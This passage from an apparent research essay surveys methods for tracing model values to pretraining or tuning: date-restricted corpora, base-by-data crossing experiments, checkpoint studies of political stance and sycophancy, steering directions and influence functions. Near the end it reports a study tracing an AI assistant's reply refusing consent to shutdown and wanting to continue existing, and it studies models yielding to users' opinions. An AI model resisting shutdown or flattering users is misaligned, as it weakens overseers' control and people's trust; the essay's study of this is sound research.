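Filtering AI out of modern text therefore gives the closer comparison for studying how text about AI affects a model's values. A date cutoff is better for testing whether a behaviour can arise in a model trained only on text from before there were AI assistants to imitate. Researchers could combine the two methods by training models on corpora ending in 2021 and 2024, each with and without discussion of AI. If the models trained on the unfiltered corpora differed but those trained on the filtered ones did not, the newer discussion of AI would be the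 likely cause. If the models trained on the filtered corpora also differed, that would suggest an effect of text written by chatbots or of some other recent change.

Old text may affect general ability in ways that later training doesn't repair. *Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, which compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, found that a model performs worse when its pretraining text and its test material come from different periods, and that fine-tuning does not overcome this. The dilemmas about AI would be particularly unsuitable for talkie. A fairer version might ask about a clerk who is training a successor and can secretly teach him to serve the clerk's interests. Giving this version to the filtered and unfiltered models as well would show whether the filter changed their attitude to such conduct in general or only their expectations of an AI.

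### What models say about themselves

The choice of method matters most for statements such as "I am conscious" or "I have no feelings". A modern model could have learned either sentence from people's writing about AI, from chatbot transcripts or from the examples used in tuning. Identifying the source is a first step in deciding what the statement is evidence of.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced such statements through two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The study collected about 90,000 continuations from 66 pretraining checkpoints and three stages of post-training, and searched four training datasets for the relevant phrases. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the conversations used for tuning. Supervised fine-tuning made the models speak as AIs by default, and preference tuning then suppressed their claims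 to be conscious. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the tuned models mostly behaved like base models again.

Šekrst argues that a machine's statement about its inner states is evidence for them only if the statement refers to the machine that produces it and the reported state is among the statement's causes. On this account, knowing where a statement came from is not enough to make it trustworthy. If a model denies being conscious because its tuning examples contained that denial, its statement is evidence about the examples, not about whether it is conscious. The same applies to a model trained to say that it is conscious.

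A restricted corpus can rule out some sources but cannot satisfy these conditions. If a model pretrained on text from before 1931 produced the sentence "I am afraid of being switched off", it could not have copied it from a chatbot in its corpus, but it could have adapted it from a character in a novel who feared death. The "I" would then not refer to the model. talkie's tuning also included conversations with Claude, so its statements about itself may have a modern source. Using the base model, or one tuned only on old text, would exclude that source. To test the second condition, researchers would need to change the internal state that the model supposedly reports and see whether the report changes with it.

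## Crossing base models with tuning data

Pretraining a model for each condition of an experiment is expensive, at about $35,000 a run in the study by Tice and colleagues. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) considered pretraining one model on several corpora but rejected this as costly and unrealistic. Instead, they tuned each of a set of existing base models on each of several datasets.

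This crossing design is a version of the two-by-two table with base models as rows and tuning datasets as columns. Every model is tuned, so researchers avoid most of the difficulty of questioning an untuned model.

The base model and the tuning data can seem to interact when they don't, because results vary by chance with the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. Suppose that repeated runs of each combination differ with a standard deviation of 0.05. An interaction estimated from one run of each of four combinations then has a standard error of 0.10, so an apparent interaction of 0.1 could easily be noise. Three runs of each combination reduce the standard error to about 0.06.

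### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Christian and colleagues began with ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They asked each one for the greatest or the worst thing ever, in 54 wordings. For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

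Both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, on average, but the gap was smaller for the Llama-based models. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

These public models also differed in their preference data and training methods, so the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models, one from a small Llama and one from a small Gemma, using the same settings and data for both. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection or 13,000 to 106,000 from the Unified Feedback collection.

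On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over about the first third, and then stayed roughly constant. Runs with more data ended with a smaller gap, and nearly closing it took about 100,000 pairs. The choice of collection made little difference.

A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and the other two remained after training on more than 100,000 pairs, so training on that many pairs does not always remove differences between base models.

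A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team, Yang and colleagues, had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Their method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training on that many preferences would leave such a gap.

### Tracing the gap to pretraining

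Meta and Google had already tuned the Llama and Gemma models that Christian and colleagues started from, so the gap could have come from the companies' own post-training. To check, the researchers looked at the probabilities that the purely pretrained versions assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same split.

They also compared models by running the KL formula backwards. The formula gives the tuned model that results from a base model and a reward, so for any two models, π₁ and π₂, one can work out the reward that would turn the first into the second:

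r(x,y) = β · log[ π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ] + c(x)

Here c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, the words with the highest implicit reward are those with the highest probability under Llama relative to Gemma.

In practice, the log-ratio gives too much importance to words that neither model would say. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log-ratio of 6.9. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 1.1, although it makes a far greater difference to what the models say. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

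score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability under π₁ and q its probability under π₂. The ordinary word now scores 0.44, and the meaningless token scores less than a hundred-millionth.

To test the score, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". The score ranked all ten words first among the differences from the original model. When they compared Llama with Gemma on a prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

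Those 21 comparisons used models that Meta and Google had tuned, so they can't separate the effects of the companies' pretraining from those of their post-training. The main evidence for pretraining is the noun probabilities in one pair of small pretrained models. They show that a gap existed before tuning, but not how much of the later gap came from the earlier one.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a fuller crossing to study a different value, the balance between kindness and accuracy in feedback. It crosses two base models, Qwen and Llama, with two feedback datasets and two training methods, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, for eight combinations. According to Christian and colleagues, it also found that the choice of base model had a lasting effect, since the gaps between models narrowed during training but did not close.

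### Swapping instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues studied cognitive biases, systematic departures from rational choice. For example, a model shows a framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. To measure anchoring, the researchers asked a model to choose an allocation, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

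The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets their developers had originally used to tune them. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset with three seeds, making 12 models, and measured 32 biases in each.

The original tuned models showed some biases in opposite directions. On a test of whether existing beliefs affect the judgement of valid arguments, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models still had positive ones.

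To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point. They then grouped the models by base or by tuning data and calculated how well each grouping fitted. One measure, the silhouette score, is an average over all the models of

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. A score of 1 means tight, separate groups, and 0 means that they overlap.

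| Grouping | Silhouette, by bias | Silhouette, by individual scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Same tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning makes small adjustments. The base model did matter more than the tuning data, but the scores for both were close to zero. Models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same base, so most of the distance between two models remained even when they shared a base. The corresponding figure for tuning data was 4%.

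Some of that distance was due to chance. With the same base model and data, a bias almost disappeared under some seeds and scored much higher under others. When the researchers averaged the three seeds and compared the result with the original tuned model, the correlation across biases was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations are also low because, to save computation, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

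Models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, again on two datasets, showed the same pattern. Shortcuts in the main experiment are therefore unlikely to explain why the models grouped by base model.

The result applies less clearly to values. Preferring a sure gain to a gamble is different from holding a view on the death penalty, although the 32 biases do include stereotyping and favouring one's own group. Flan and Tulu-2 were also not designed to change these biases. Tuning data with little bearing on a question may leave the base model's answer largely unchanged, but data that addresses the question directly could have a much larger effect.

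### Varying the mix of opinions

Liu and colleagues used data that does address the question, tuning Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models on survey answers. They varied the share of answers from one group, such as Democrats, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and took the rest from the opposing group. They repeated this for education and religion, and compared five training sequences: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced mix, except when they were testing how to remove a leaning.

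For half of the survey questions, the training data contained 25 rewordings each. On these questions, most of the tuned models leaned further toward the larger group than their data did, which the researchers call amplification. If 70% of the examples were Democratic and a model's agreement score was 0.85, the amplification would be 15 points. The table shows the average amplification for political party, excluding the balanced mix and the two extremes.

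| Training sequence | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

The base model made little difference after supervised fine-tuning, but a large difference when GRPO followed. Chance could explain the large difference, because GRPO learns from answers the model samples during training. When the researchers repeated the party experiment with three seeds, the agreement scores of Qwen and OLMo after GRPO typically varied by 0.064 at a given mix, compared with 0.023 and 0.012 after DPO. But Qwen also had the lowest amplification after GRPO on education and religion, so the base model probably does affect how GRPO works.

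Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. If 70% of the answers to a question are Democratic, a model that learned this proportion perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7, but scoring only its most probable answer would show complete agreement with Democrats. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell in all five sequences, most sharply after supervised fine-tuning, but some remained. The amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

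The models still moved toward the larger group on the other half of the questions, which had no rewordings in the training data, but they usually leaned less strongly than the data did. For party, average amplification ranged from −10.5 to 4.9 points.

More seriously, the models may have learned option numbers along with opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the agreement score usually moved in the opposite direction as the mix changed. Option numbers probably don't explain everything, because smaller models also acquired the leanings from these models' answers to unrelated tasks, including mathematics problems without numbered options. But an agreement score from one fixed order is weak evidence of a political view.

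This experiment also reveals little about the base models' initial opinions, because training on a balanced mix largely removed any initial leaning before the final stage. The results show how different base models respond to opinion data, whereas Christian and colleagues measured a difference that existed before tuning.

### Which methods undo an earlier preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training could remove a leaning. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each base model on each of the 11 party mixes. The resulting Llama models ranged from no agreement with Democrats to almost complete agreement. Liu and colleagues then trained all the fine-tuned models further, trying all 11 mixes in the final stage. The table shows how many of the 11 starting models never reached equal agreement with the two parties, whatever the final mix.

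| Further training | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Further supervised fine-tuning removed the political leaning of every model with a final mix between 40% and 60% Democratic. It was therefore the most predictable method, although it also amplified imbalances in its own data.

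The comparison puts the two longer sequences at a disadvantage. Their middle stage used the same unbalanced mix as the first, so these models had two rounds of training in one direction before the final stage, which was meant to reverse it. The extra round, as well as the combination of methods, may have contributed to their poor results.

Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily their answers change. The researchers scaled down the weight changes from the last stage of training and counted how many answers switched to the other party's. In models that had gone from a Republican leaning to a Democratic one in two stages, 59% switched, compared with 1% in models that had leaned Democratic throughout. Some switching is expected, because weakening the last stage partly restores the one before, but the test shows that the earlier leaning was still recoverable. A crossing experiment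 that records only final answers would not detect this.

### Archaic bird names

A small tuning dataset can bring out behaviour that appears nowhere in its examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 now-obsolete names from Audubon's *The Birds of America*. As Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, such training can lead a model to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century.

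A list of birds doesn't contain the number of US states, so when the tuned model answered 38, it must have drawn on something it had learned earlier. The persona selection view explains why so few examples are enough. Suppose a nineteenth-century speaker would be ten times as likely as a modern one to use each old bird name. If each name counted as independent evidence, six of them would multiply the odds of a nineteenth-century speaker by a million. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the tuning data only has to identify the speaker, since the model can learn what else that speaker would say from pretraining.

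*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. A follow-up experiment suggests that this was due to the tuning data, rather than to those models having learned less about the period. When Clarke and colleagues trained a Qwen model on old bird names given to a user called Michael, about 8% of its answers to Michael on other subjects sounded nineteenth-century. The figure rose to 72% when they added examples in which other users received bird names still in use today. The added examples contained nothing archaic, so Qwen could already produce the nineteenth-century persona. A crossing experiment that used only the old names would have underestimated what the base model had learned.

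Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which summarizes the essay by Marks and colleagues, leaves open whether tuning may also give models goals beyond producing plausible text. Giving an outdated number of states doesn't reveal a model's values, although a model that writes as a Victorian may well adopt Victorian opinions.

The experiment also can't show where GPT-4.1 learned to write this way. The model could have learned it from nineteenth-century books or from modern novels and histories about the period. Repeating the training on a model whose corpus contained nothing written before 1950 would help to distinguish these sources. If that model also began to answer like a Victorian, modern writing about the period would be enough to produce the style.

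### What a difference between base models can mean

Crossing experiments are cheap because another organisation has already paid for the pretraining. They can show that a difference comes from the base model, but "the base model" here includes everything its developer did before the experiment. Meta and Google have not released the full corpora used to train Llama and Gemma, and the two models that Christian and colleagues tuned also differ in size, tokenizer and earlier post-training. Llama's preference for "Freedom" could come from the web pages Meta chose, from a filter that removed some of them, or from a later stage of training.

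The pretraining data for OLMo and T5 is public, but the models also differ in architecture and size, so differences between them can't be attributed to the text alone. None of these experiments repeated the pretraining with a new seed, so the base effect also includes chance variation from the original run.

Tuning data can also bring in values from another base model. Liu and colleagues trained student models on other models' answers to unrelated tasks. Pairs of teachers with opposite leanings differed by 63 points in agreement on average, and their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The transferred difference was small, but crossing experiments often use instruction data written by a chatbot. If one of the base models comes from the same family as that chatbot, the base and the data are not fully separate.

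Base models that differ only in a known part of their corpus would remove most of this ambiguity. The four models from Tice and colleagues come close, and also tuning each of them with a second recipe would cross corpus with tuning data. The talkie model and its modern twin differ in more ways, but they at least have the same architecture and used the same amount of computation.

Varying the mix of opinions in the tuning data could then measure the effect of a pretraining corpus by how much tuning it takes to offset it. Researchers could teach talkie and its twin the same answer format, then train both with DPO on pairs of answers for and against spanking, varying the share of pairs that prefer the answer against it. If talkie needed 80% of pairs to oppose spanking before its answers split evenly, and the twin needed 45%, the difference in pretraining would correspond to 35 percentage points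 of the tuning mix. Researchers would need to train each model with several seeds and present the options in both orders.

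## Following a value through checkpoints, representations and documents

Crossing experiments compare models only after training has ended. Researchers can also follow one model through training by questioning its checkpoints, the copies of its weights saved along the way. They can look inside the network for directions that correspond to a value, or search the corpus for documents that pushed the model toward an answer. These methods work on existing models, without a new pretraining run.

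### Stances during post-training

Bhatia and colleagues questioned checkpoints throughout the post-training of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. For each topic, they estimated the average probability that an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral. They then calculated the drift magnitude of each stance over a training stage:

M(stance) = p(stance at the end) − p(stance at the start)

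They also measured drift time, the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before a stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest level.

Supervised fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The difference between the two results must therefore come from the tuning data.

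The speed of the change is harder to interpret, because a base model's measured stance can shift as soon as it learns to answer at all, even if its leaning stays the same.

Preference tuning on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, usually had smaller effects. The table shows the change in the probability of support under three methods. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model.

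| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call this drift minimal, but that description doesn't fit all of the results. On the topic of immigration, SimPO had a slightly larger effect than fine-tuning on Alpaca, and its effect on the topic of climate change was larger still.

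The methods differed more when the two answers in each pair took opposite sides. On 9,453 such pairs, PPO left support for immigration almost unchanged whichever side the data favoured. DPO raised support by 0.53 when the data favoured support, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when the data favoured that, a stance the model had rarely taken. The log-odds formula predicts something similar, because a shift of a given size may not be enough to make a rare answer the most common one.

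A training stage can therefore look unimportant because its data contained little about a value, or because its penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When the researchers weakened PPO's penalty, the model's stances changed more.

### How much a model yields, and on which questions

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints, including some from pretraining, across 30 lineages. A lineage is the series of checkpoints that leads to one released model.

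In one test item, a narrator bakes cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and puts in peanuts instead of chocolate chips. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The amount of yielding is

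P(changes verdict | opposing opinion) − P(changes verdict | neutral remark)

averaged over both planted verdicts and 240 moral accounts. The neutral remark matters because models often abandon a planted verdict without any pressure.

Most lineages already yielded before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when its developers introduced data that included instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from the first available checkpoint, while yielding in Apertus v1 8B stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, yielding changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the release, rising in some and falling in others.

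Huang and Cai also asked whether models give way on the same questions throughout training. For each account, they measured how far an opposing opinion shifted the log-odds of changing the verdict. They then tried to predict the released model's shifts from an earlier checkpoint. One predictor used only the checkpoint's answers without pressure, and another added its shifts under pressure. The gain from adding them is

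I = 1 − (squared error with the shifts) / (squared error without them)

calculated on accounts that the researchers had held out. If the shifts reduce the error from 100 to 97, I is 0.03, which was the median for base models across the 29 lineages. The released model scores 1, but only because it is then predicting itself.

The table gives the scores for two models built on the OLMo-3 7B base, using all 13 of the study's pressure wordings.

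| Source of the prediction | Instruct model | Think model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Best sibling (tuned differently from the same base) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Own fine-tuning checkpoint | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Own DPO checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Most of this pattern therefore formed during each model's own post-training. Poor measurement of the base model probably does not explain its low scores, because the same base predicted five other models much better, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. Those five had gone from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

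Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both started from Llama 3.1 8B, but they responded very differently to the opposing opinion on the peanut account. It raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant.

The score of 0.03 may understate pretraining's effect on where a model gives way, because it leaves out everything that the base model's answers without pressure already predict. Within a single model, answers without pressure explained a median of 71% of the variation in one of the pressure effects. Pretraining could shape a model's ordinary moral leanings, and those leanings could affect where it gives way.

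### What the timing of a change can't show

If a value appears during a stage, that stage contributed to it, but earlier stages may have been just as necessary. Suppose pretraining raises the log-odds of an answer from −8 to −3. The probability rises from 0.0003 to 0.05, a change few tests would detect. Tuning then adds 4 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 0.73. On a chart of the checkpoints, the value would seem to come from tuning, although pretraining supplied more of the change in log-odds. Without the earlier rise, the same tuning would have raised the probability to only 0.02.

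In the arithmetic experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, someone working from the checkpoints of a single model alone would have dated the skill to reinforcement learning. Only the comparison with models that had less exposure during pretraining showed that pretraining was necessary.

Finding a value in a base model doesn't establish that ordinary web text produced it. The base version of OLMo-3 had already been through midtraining on instructions, and its yielding rose during that stage. Researchers who test only the finished base model would attribute the rise to pretraining in general. Huang and Cai say they can locate changes but can't isolate their cause, because data, objective and length of training change together.

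*Do LLMs Have Values?* measures the difference between base and chat models more coarsely, with a single coefficient, but its results suggest that one number is not enough. The researchers placed each model on a two-dimensional map of values and measured its distance from the human average. Tuning brought Qwen3-4B closer, from 6.4 units to 0.9, but took Qwen3-0.6B further away, from 2.4 to 10.6. Across the 24 pairs in the Qwen and Llama families, tuning moved the model closer in 11 and further away in 13.

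Distances on such a map are rough, and the regression uses value scores instead. But if those scores also move in opposite directions, the coefficient could be near zero even though tuning changed almost every model.

The paper also labels a value "pre-train locked" if prompts, written reasoning and fine-tuning all fail to move it far enough. Of 20 combinations of model and value, only tradition in Qwen2.5-7B qualified. Because the label is a default for values these methods fail to move, it is not evidence that pretraining text produced the value. Earlier post-training could also have made it hard to move.

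### Questioning base and chat models

Comparisons between base and chat models also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to rate fictional people, for example as job applicants or tenants. The base models gave far more invalid answers than the tuned ones, often listing several ratings or ignoring the format.

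Dropping invalid answers can hide whether tuning raised or lowered a model's support for a policy. Suppose a base model gives valid answers 30% of the time, and 60% of those favour the policy. If the remaining 70% could have gone either way, the true level of support is anywhere between 18% and 88%. A tuned model that always gives a valid answer and supports the policy 75% of the time might be more or less supportive than its base model.

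Many of the tuned models in the study rated marginalised groups more favourably than the human participants did, but stereotypes persisted in tasks that measured them less directly. Weeber and colleagues suggest, much as Jung and colleagues did, that naming a group triggers the socially desirable answers taught in post-training. Direct questions can therefore overstate how much tuning changed the models.

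Plain prompts can also understate what a base model has learned. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had base models label moral claims as true or false without human answers to learn from. The procedure starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels so that the model can easily predict each one from the others and none contradict each other.

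On 2,024 everyday moral judgments, all four base models agreed with human labels at least 81% of the time this way. With a plain prompt, they had done worse than their chat versions, and the smallest Llama had done barely better than chance. On a set of commonsense moral questions, Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96%. A checkpoint study that uses plain prompts might therefore date moral knowledge to post-training even though the base model already had it.

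The comparison is slightly uneven because the chat models did not get the same search for consistent labels. It also tests whether a model can reproduce the judgments of mostly English-speaking annotators, so a base model could label theft as wrong 96% of the time and still write a cheerful story about a thief.

Using one format for every checkpoint only partly solves the problem. Huang and Cai used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which base models can follow. But for some released models, including OLMo-3 7B Instruct, the results agreed less well with results from the chat format people normally use. Researchers therefore need to test tuned models in both formats.

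### Whether tuned models slide back

If a tendency from pretraining survives tuning, further training might bring it out again. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "elasticity" to mean a tuned model's tendency to return toward its pretrained behaviour when trained further.

Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, since better predictions allow text to be stored in less space. They argue that when new training disturbs the model, the damage to each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to its size. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and tuning a billion, the tuned behaviour would degrade about a thousand times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

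In one experiment, models tuned to write positive film reviews were then trained on negative ones. They lost the positive tone quickly at first, then more slowly as they neared their pretrained behaviour. Models with more positive training lost it faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

The fall alone is weak evidence for elasticity, because the second dataset pushed directly against the first. The slowdown is better evidence, but the clearest test would use later training unrelated to the value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment on compassion for animals is closer to that test, because its later training was unrelated to compassion. However, the compassion came from documents added during midtraining, so losing it doesn't show that the model returned to its original pretraining in particular.

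Date-restricted models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could tune talkie and its modern twin until they gave the same answers on some moral question, then train both on unrelated text. If each model slid back toward the answers it gave before tuning, the two models' answers would diverge again.

### Moral directions inside the network

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks for moral concepts in the activations of seven base models and their tuned versions. It uses moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that distinguishes concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

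As Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for character traits, they subtracted average activations to get a direction v for each concern, using about 200 short scenarios per concern. To test it, they ran Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern through the model and calculated a score for each post:

score = v · h

where h is the post's activation. If v captures care, posts labelled as being about care should tend to score higher than the rest.

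All five directions separated the posts to some extent in all seven base models, so post-training was not needed to create them. The separation was sometimes slight. The researchers report that a post with the relevant label outscored one without it more than 55% of the time in every case, compared with 50% for guessing. They also used the layer with the widest separation for each concern, which makes the results somewhat better than a typical layer would give.

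Tuning then changed the directions differently in each model. The gap between the two groups of posts widened by 0.35 standard deviations for care in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it shrank for all five concerns. Each company used its own tuning recipe, so the differences could come from the recipes, the base models or both.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for character traits early in the pretraining of OLMo-3 and Apertus, and found that these directions could still steer the tuned models. Pretraining can therefore supply a representation of a trait long before a company gives the model an assistant's character.

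### Representing a value and acting on it

A direction for care, like one for cruelty, doesn't show how the model itself tends to answer. It may also partly reflect the topic of a post, since posts about care mention injury and illness more often than posts about authority do.

Steering gives better evidence that a direction affects answers. Yu and colleagues added multiples of each direction to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the score for that concern rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions also shifted answers about political ideology.

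This shows that researchers can change an answer by intervening on a direction, but not that the direction determines the answer without their intervention, or that the model would act accordingly outside a questionnaire. Jung and colleagues found that questionnaire scores can be a poor guide to what models do in practical tasks.

Steering can still help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning. Steering of the same relative size changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers more than three times as much after tuning as before, with an average slope of 1.42 compared with 0.41. In the Qwen models, tuning reduced the effect by a factor of two to four. In both families, the base model already had the directions, and tuning changed how strongly they affected the answers.

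A base model's activations may also contain some information about how its tuned versions will behave. Huang and Cai used the activations of base models to try to predict where the released models would yield. Their predictions improved on those made from the base models' answers by 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32-billion-parameter ones. But activations from unrelated models sometimes improved predictions by up to 0.11, so only part of the gain may be specific to the shared base.

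Testing talkie for the same directions, with scenarios in period language, would show whether modern text is necessary for them. It probably isn't, since nineteenth-century writing is full of sermons and appeals for charity. A more useful test is whether the same amount of steering along these directions changes talkie's answers as much as its twin's.

### Influence functions

Researchers can use influence functions to find which documents produced an answer. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training document counted slightly more. Koh and Liang brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017.

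Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n documents. Now give document z a small extra weight ε. At a minimum, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the weights must shift by an amount dθ that restores this balance:

H · dθ + ε · ∇L(z) = 0

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which points in the direction that would raise that loss fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. Solving for dθ and applying the chain rule gives the effect on any quantity f that depends on the weights:

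influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

To trace a value, f could be the log-odds of a modern answer over an older one. A positive influence then means that giving the document more weight makes the modern answer more likely relative to the older one. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it changes f by about −influence/n.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, with ∇f = 2, H = 4 and ∇L(z) = −3. The influence of document z is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. Removing z from a training set of 1,000 documents would lower the log-odds by about 0.0015.

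Real models are far too large for the exact calculation. talkie has 13 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries. One approximation, TracIn, leaves the Hessian out and adds up gradients at saved checkpoints:

influence of z on f ≈ −Σ η · ∇f · ∇L(z)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The score is high if training on z would have moved the weights in a direction that raises f. Other methods, such as TRAK and LoGra, compress the gradients so that they take less space to store and less computation to compare.

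Even so, scoring an entire corpus at a single checkpoint takes about as much computation as one pass of pretraining, because both compute a gradient for each piece of text. For talkie, that would be about 2 × 10²² operations, enough to train another restricted model of the same size. A team that stores the compressed gradients can reuse them for other questions, and most teams reduce the computation further by scoring only a sample.

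Influence functions also work best for small changes to the training data when the model is near a minimum of its training loss, and developers usually stop pretraining before the model reaches one. Removing one of a thousand similar pamphlets may change almost nothing because the others express the same view, so low scores for every pamphlet don't rule out a large effect from the whole group. Adding the scores gives an estimate for the group, but the estimate becomes less reliable as more documents are removed. Removing everything written after 1930 is a very large change, so influence functions can't replace a date-restricted model.

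### Tracing an answer to documents

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic examined a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to continue existing. They used influence functions, approximating the Hessian with a simpler matrix, to search part of the pretraining data for the passages that most increased the probability of this reply.

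For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages mostly shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they were closer in meaning to the reply and dealt with themes such as the survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions. This fits the idea that models can learn from fiction how an AI should behave.

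But the scores apply to pretrained models, and a tuned assistant wrote the reply. They identify text that would make a pretrained model more likely to produce those words, so they miss whatever post-training contributed. Tice and colleagues tested a similar idea more directly by pretraining a model without most discussion of AI.

Scores from different methods can also disagree. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, DATE-LM, that tested such methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text and tracing facts. No method was best at all three. The paper also cites research on facts in which the most influential passages did not always state the fact in question, although the mismatch narrowed in larger models. Checking whether a method has found the right documents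 is even harder for a value, because there is no single statement to look for.

A plain text search, like Šekrst's search for denials of consciousness, takes less computation and is easier to check. It works for stock phrases, but millions of documents can express the same attitude to divorce or punishment without sharing any wording.

### Influence without a target

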